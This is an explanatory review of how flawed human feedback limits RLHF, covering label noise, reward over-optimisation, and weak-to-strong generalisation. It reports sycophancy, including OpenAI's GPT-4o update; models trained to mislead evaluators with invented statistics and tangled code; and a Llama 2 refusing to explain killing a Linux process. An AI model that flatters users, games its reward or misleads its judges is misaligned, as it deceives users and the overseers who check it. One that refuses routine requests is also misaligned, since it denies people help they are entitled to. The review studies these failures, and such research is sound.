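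Under the Bradley–Terry formula, randomly flipped labels shrink the gap in reward without reversing it, which explains much of the difference. Halving the gap therefore doesn't mean the reward model has learned half as much. If every gap shrank equally, developers could compensate by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

But Wu also found a loss that a weaker penalty wouldn't repair. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu then judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is picked, yet the benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and vanished at 50%. The flawed reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would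 have seen steady improvement.

Which pairs were mislabelled mattered as much as how many. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The three-day retest showed that labellers are least consistent on close calls, so real errors probably cluster where they do the most damage. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary labelling because it reversed every close call, whereas a labeller who is guessing gets half of them right.

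### Confident answers and long answers

Some errors consistently lean in one direction, and collecting more labels doesn't remove them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer cautiously, authoritatively or in their usual manner. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

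| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. The researchers' own marks aren't a perfect standard, because they had a hypothesis to test and checked only 300 answers, but these limits can hardly explain an elevenfold difference. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered an answer's overall quality rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Labellers may therefore notice a mistake and still prefer the answer that contains it.

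Labellers also tend to choose the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and later studies found the same (cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, estimated how much length affected the preferences of 51 practising lawyers. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents to an excellent, good or intermediate standard. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers picked the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. Those documents were usually longer, so the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length, and lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. On this evidence, about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance (roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points) was associated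 with length.

Not all of that is bias. As Yang and colleagues point out, a legal memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer. Removing the effect of length can make a reward model worse at predicting preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods of removing it that lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer. Random labelling errors seem to make reward models rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Labellers also favour answers that match their own beliefs, which encourages sycophancy.

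### When the labellers are experts

The lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, yet each agreed with the majority of the others only 66% of the time. This rate is lower than that of the 2020 contractors, but the comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues deliberately made the differences in quality hard to see and the lawyers usually saw different versions of each document. Pooling all the lawyers' choices helped a great deal, producing rankings that had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

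Pooling is harder to justify for the three certified psychiatrists studied in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising together. Intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

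Agreement was lowest on whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system, with an α of −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

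Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings gives a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement. But their figures may overstate the difficulty for preference training. If one psychiatrist is stricter than another, their ratings differ on every answer, but they may still prefer the same answer from a pair. This can produce a negative α even when no two of them rank the answers in opposite orders. The psychiatrists in the study weren't asked to compare answers, and three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would disagree.

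### What are labellers for?

When two labellers disagree about a fact, such as whether a drug interacts with alcohol, at least one of them is wrong, but perhaps neither is wrong when they disagree about whether a condolence letter should mention religion. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often leave unclear which sort of question they are asking, and distinguishes three roles for labellers. They can apply the developers' own standards to cases the developers have no time to judge (extension), help to establish a fact, which may be a fact about what a community thinks (evidence), or decide how the system should behave (authority).

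| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a good test? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Yes, especially agreement with the developers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, but shared mistakes pass it |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | No |

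Stiennon and colleagues judged labellers by their agreement with the researchers, which fits the view of labelling as an extension of the researchers' own judgement. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful, so their low agreement with its researchers (63%) isn't necessarily a fault. On matters of taste, it may reflect how often the two groups want the same thing. But a worker who prefers an answer because of a link that turns out to be dead has made a mistake.

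A single preference label mixes these questions. Coyne recommends separating them and collecting each judgement in the way that suits it. For the answers the psychiatrists rated, a panel representing the public could decide whether a chatbot must always state that it isn't a professional, and clinicians could judge whether its advice fits the evidence. The clinicians would still need to agree more than the three psychiatrists did, whose ratings of correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence, had a correlation of only 0.20.

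Where labellers have authority, the judgement ceiling doesn't apply, although developers can still choose an unrepresentative panel or combine its votes badly.

### What more time and expertise can fix

Discussion can greatly reduce disagreement. Researchers on the summarisation study agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. The psychiatrists' joint session had no such effect, perhaps because they discussed the scales and some practice answers rather than the 360 answers themselves, or because they disagreed about what a chatbot should do. Agreement after a discussion may only mean that one person persuaded the rest.

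Spending longer on each judgement doesn't necessarily make it better. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study also scored documents against detailed checklists written by legal experts. Scoring a document took a median of 4.7 minutes, while comparing two took 1.9, but the document written to the higher standard got the higher checklist score only 54% of the time.

Time helps most when labellers use it to look something up. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. At the study's typical rate of about £13 an hour, they had less than three minutes to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

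## What happens when training outruns what labellers can check?

Labellers judge answers from an early version of the model, but training changes what the model writes. If training goes on long enough, the training score can keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### The score rises after quality has peaked

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a model. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Then they optimised a language model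 against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest training score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the answers that users see away from the starting distribution, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

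Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d · (g − h · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − h · log d)

Here g describes the initial gain and h the harm that builds up with distance. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the method. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.)

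Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = g/(2h), and quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(g/h − 1), and quality returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. In both cases, going past the second distance makes the optimised model worse than the original, although its training score may be the highest yet.

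Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller h, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than guessing. A larger language model started out better, so it gained less from optimisation, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's. Perhaps most surprisingly, the KL penalty, which developers add to keep the model close to its starting point, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier in these experiments. It didn't give better answers at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn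 that this may depend on their settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve used for reinforcement learning to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

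### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with higher scores then favours quality and noise equally, so average quality still rises, by half a point for each extra point of score.

Quality falls only if the reward model's score and the answers' true quality diverge as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, past the point where length helps. They think failures like this, on answers unlike the training data, account for most of h.

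The gold model's scores define the truth, so its labels can't be wrong and none of this is due to the judgement ceiling. Gao and colleagues state that errors in the labels also cause over-optimisation, but their set-up leaves those errors out.

Collecting new comparisons during training is an obvious remedy for a reward model that has drifted out of its depth. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for it. Split the total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k) · (g − h · log(d/k)), so k rounds add up to

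d · (g − h · log d + h · log k).

The gain over a single round is h · d · log k. This assumes that g and h stay the same in every round and that distances add, neither of which was tested.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, using five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to any over-optimisation, even when n reached 12,500. With reinforcement learning, preventing over-optimisation also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered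 quality considerably.

The ensemble works because the five models make different mistakes, so an answer that one of them scores too highly usually gets a low score from another. But if most labellers favour a wrong answer, all five models learn to favour it, and taking the lowest score doesn't help.

### How much more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

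Their reasoning starts from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies, on average, at most σ · √(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if a fraction p of all answers suit a given prompt, about 2pM of those are usable. No method can then gain more than

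σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that training allows. Spending more K than about log(pM) brings no further gain, and it risks over-optimisation.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the qualities of different answers are unrelated. Under that assumption, comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest, yet developers build reward models to score answers that nobody has compared. The experiment is therefore better evidence. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels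 contained noise. Peak quality certainly grows slowly, but the exact shape of that growth is less certain.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%, a small improvement for 500 times as much labelling. More comparisons would still increase the gain, with no upper limit.

### The "alignment ceiling"

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the word "ceiling" in a different sense. It is a position paper about what it calls objective mismatch. Reward model training, language model training and the final evaluation are not mathematically linked. Developers nevertheless tend to assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, and may use extra computing power to look for runs in which the reward rises steadily, which makes a mismatch more likely.

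One example is a version of Llama 2, Meta's chat model, that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. Labellers who knew what a process was are unlikely to have wanted that refusal. More likely, the training rewarded caution about violent words and no evaluation caught the result in time, so better judges wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

Lambert and Calandra also note that reward models typically predict only 60–75% of labellers' choices on new pairs, and that nobody knows how high this figure could go. The rate at which labellers agree with each other gives a rough idea of the limit. If two equally reliable labellers agree 73% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a single labeller's choice about 84% of the time. Disagreement among labellers therefore explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

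### How a 60–40 preference becomes 96%

In the gold-model experiments, the labels were either right or wrong at random. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines what happens when labellers are consistently biased toward a wrong answer. It focuses on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false.

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let s(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the probability that the starting model endorses it. Preference training, in its ideal form, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β · r) and divides by Z. The tuned model's probability of agreeing is therefore the average of s · exp(β · r) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(β · r). Subtracting q gives the covariance theorem:

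change in agreement = Cov(s, exp(β · r)) / Z.

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than the others. Because s is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = q · (1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. The factor q · (1 − q) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user, or almost never does. Training has most effect where the model was undecided.

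When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change is roughly β · q · (1 − q) times the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections. Weak optimisation therefore makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and less sycophantic if corrections do. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

Suppose labellers prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and that all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another. At β = 1, m₁ is 1.5 times m₀. With m₀ set to 1, Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15, and agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9.1 percentage points, to 39.1%. In general, the odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and each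 unit of β multiplies them by 1.5. The table shows the result for this and two other levels of labeller preference.

| Labellers who prefer agreement | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 30% | 39.1% | 76.5% | 96.1% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 30% | 30.8% | 34.4% | 39.0% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 30% | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.7% |

In the first row, 40% of labellers prefer the correction, but a model that usually corrected the user ends up agreeing almost every time. In the last row, 60% prefer the truth, and the same optimisation nearly eliminates sycophancy.

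These values of β are not extreme numerically, since the KL penalties in Coste and colleagues' experiments, from 0.01 to 0.2, correspond to β between 100 and 5. But reward models use different scales, and real training usually stops well before it reaches the theoretical optimum. The percentages therefore illustrate the direction and mechanism of the effect and are not forecasts for any actual model.

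Because rewards also vary within each group, weak and strong optimisation can have opposite effects on agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5% are so well put that they have a reward of 5. The average correction gets only 0.25, so weak optimisation increases agreement. At β = 1, however, the exponential gives the few excellent corrections so much weight that m₀ is 8.4 while m₁ is 2.7, and agreement falls. With rare, very flattering answers, weak optimisation could instead reduce agreement and strong optimisation increase it.

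### Do reward models favour agreement?

Labellers have to prefer agreeing answers for the reward gap to favour agreement, but preferring them in most comparisons isn't enough. Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, taken over pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), so the average reward favours correction. This assumes that labellers' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they fit it badly, even the sign can be wrong.

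Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions modified to include either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

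The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a fine-tuned model that had not yet been trained on preferences. As n increased, the model agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning.

So the mechanism works as predicted once a reward model is biased towards agreement. The experiment doesn't show whether labellers caused that bias, because it measured reward models and not people, and a reward model can favour agreement through its own errors. For evidence about people, Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. On 60–70% of prompts the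 scores favoured the correction, and on those prompts more optimisation makes the model more truthful.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 30%. They prove that their version of the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires the developer to know which of the user's beliefs are false. This is easy where a reliable answer key exists, but where labellers share the misconception, the developer lacks that knowledge.

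They also conjecture that the bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to mark down a correction of it, while an independent labeller may not share the belief.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Users of a public chatbot are in that position. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

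OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed in some cases. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

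This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the causes. It still fits the theory well. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement, a reward signal built from their ratings will favour agreement, and optimisation will magnify that preference. But the case is weaker evidence about paid labellers than people often assume. The new signal came from users, who were reacting to answers about their own lives and weren't trying to assess accuracy. OpenAI didn't say where its primary signal came from. If paid labellers supplied much of it, as they did for InstructGPT, their judgement was restraining sycophancy until users' ratings diluted it.

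OpenAI's checks before the release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model on the basis of the good test results and user response. It saw the problem after about two days of watching early use and feedback. People could recognise the fault, but asking them to rate a single pleasant answer was a bad way to find it.

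### Training models to persuade

Sycophantic answers appeal to what a user already believes. A model might also learn to make wrong answers convincing to people who have no prior opinion and are trying hard to find the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering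 students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more when they were right, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, against two reward models. They fitted one to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The programming experiment therefore only imitates human feedback until the final evaluation. The reward was a reasonable stand-in, since it correlated with evaluators'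 verdicts (0.59) almost as well as evaluators did with each other (0.63).

In all three cases, people approved of the trained model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more correct. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
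|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the reading model backed up wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. It also argued for them consistently, whereas the earlier version had often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they missed these errors despite making no less effort.

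Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The evaluators had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes an ordinary reader about 15 minutes. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, they chose the wrong one of two options more than 40% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reading results therefore describe people who did not have time to check the answers properly.

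### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline in which misleading behaviour emerged by accident. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were trying to build on this work when they noticed that the trained reading model nearly always gave the same letter, A in some runs and B in others, whatever the question. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), traces this to the code.

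The paper didn't mention that the code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it, or that the reward models didn't see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

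Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, because it usually lacked the knowledge to do so and the reward didn't indicate which answers were right. The ceiling argument therefore holds here, and training could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had it write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

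They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests counts against this. When they kept the newer model and the new answer format and brought both faults back, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But in the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the training score rose, and that didn't happen here, so the older model or the old format must also have contributed. Their results do show that access to the story made the difference between learning almost nothing and learning a great deal.

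They repaired only one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that confused evaluators, but they didn't retrain the model to find out.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since real labellers have limited time and can't check every claim against a long document. This is partly right. A reward model that reads the whole story instantly has more information than a person with three minutes, so the repaired experiment is also unrealistic, at least as a model of hurried labelling. The defence is weaker for the restrictions on the language model. A developer may have to accept judges who haven't read the document, but has little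 reason to withhold it from the model answering questions about it.

Wen and colleagues trained three models on flawed rewards, and human evaluators with money at stake accepted more wrong answers from each model afterwards. The replication doesn't change those measurements. The programming result is the stronger one, since most of the problem descriptions were intact and the evaluators could run the code. The study doesn't show that ordinary preference training has this effect by default, or how large the effect would be.

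Chandna and colleagues can claim that the same kind of training made a model much more accurate once the model and its judge had the relevant text. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only that the earlier experiment measured its effect in a standard pipeline. Because they didn't repeat the human study, they can't say whether their repaired model misleads people less. It gives fewer wrong answers, but the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and the 28% that remain could be more or less convincing than before. Finding out would require showing people those answers and counting how many they accept.

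## Can a model become better than the people who judge it?

Under the ceiling argument, a model's limit is what its judges can recognise, which may be far above what they can do themselves. The argument assumes that the model learns which answers are better only from its judges and that the judges' ability is fixed. Developers can partly overcome both restrictions.

### Checking an answer instead of finding one

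Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute, because they only have to look at one possibility instead of searching through many.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. Its judge can't solve such problems, but accepts 90% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. If developers train the model to reproduce the accepted solutions, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, regardless of how often the judge could solve the problems itself. As long as the judge stays equally accurate, the model goes from 10% right to 33%, then 69%, then 91%.

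In OpenAI's summarisation study, people usually preferred the trained model's summaries of posts to those written by the original posters. The posters weren't the labellers, though, so the study doesn't show that the model wrote better summaries than its judges could have.

If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the multiplier is 1 and training achieves nothing. This is a real risk when an answer is good only if it has no flaws. For example, a program is secure only if no attack on it works, so a reviewer needs a long search to rule out attacks that its author may never have considered. Being able to do a job also doesn't guarantee being able to judge it. The practising lawyers picked the better legal document only 66.9% of the time, though they could presumably have written such documents themselves.

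Training a model can also make its judge less accurate. In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If the judge in the example accepted 48% of wrong solutions instead of 20%, the multiplier would fall from 4.5 to 1.9. More capable models may argue better for wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model argued to a judge for a single answer, right or wrong. With stronger models, judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

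### Chess players who make different mistakes

A model trained on many people can also outdo each of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small, 50-million-parameter language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models were never given a board or the rules.

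A model that perfectly imitates the players it learned from can't beat the best of them. It chooses each move as often as they do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs. The improvement comes from lowering the sampling temperature τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the model plays moves in proportion to their frequency, and near zero it almost always plays the most common one.

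Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise play a blunder, a different one for each player. Averaged across the three, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, 57% at τ = 0.5 and almost always as τ approaches zero. If all three players favoured the same blunder, it would have a probability of 60%, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time.

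At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues changed only the temperature, so better data can't explain the effect. In games played by the first model, the lower temperature increased the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model gained most in positions where weak players tend to blunder.

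The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random mistakes. The better players' choices did vary less, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that recurred, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

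The same arithmetic applies to labellers, even though the players were imitated and labellers are asked to judge. In the exact solution for preference training, β has the same effect on labellers' choices as 1/τ has on the players' moves. For the same reason, a majority of 25 labellers who are each right 70% of the time is right about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if each expert is right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, a low-temperature imitator is right in all of the areas. So a model trained on the choices of cardiologists and tax lawyers could be better than any of them across both fields, provided that the lawyers guess at random about cardiology and don't share a popular misconception. This mechanism removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

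### A strong model with a weak teacher

Before preference training starts, a model has already been trained on a large part of the web, and it may already represent the difference between a sound proof and a bad one. If so, the labels only need to indicate which parts of what it has learned the developers want it to use. This casts doubt on the first step of the ceiling argument, that everything the model learns about which answers are better comes from the training score.

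Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by substituting a small model for the human judge. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

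PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
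| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Unsupervised training beforehand, though far from fully |

The confidence reward was an extra term in the loss that strengthened the student's own predictions, including those that contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

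Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, which doesn't follow from a simple version of the ceiling argument. But they did worst at predicting preferences, the task closest to real preference training, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The "correct" labels in that task were themselves people's choices, so even a PGR of 1 would only have meant that the student predicted those choices as well as the large model can, not that it could avoid the labellers' mistakes.

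The success also depends on not fitting the weak labels too closely. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student with unlimited weak labels should end up copying its teacher perfectly, errors included, for a PGR of 0. They saw this begin to happen when the gap between the models was large, as the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment takes correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to reproduce. Human mistakes may be easier to reproduce, since human writing contains so many of them and the models are trained on it. The experiment also favoured the students because the text they had already been trained on contained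 people's good answers to similar tasks, and it may not contain superhuman ones.

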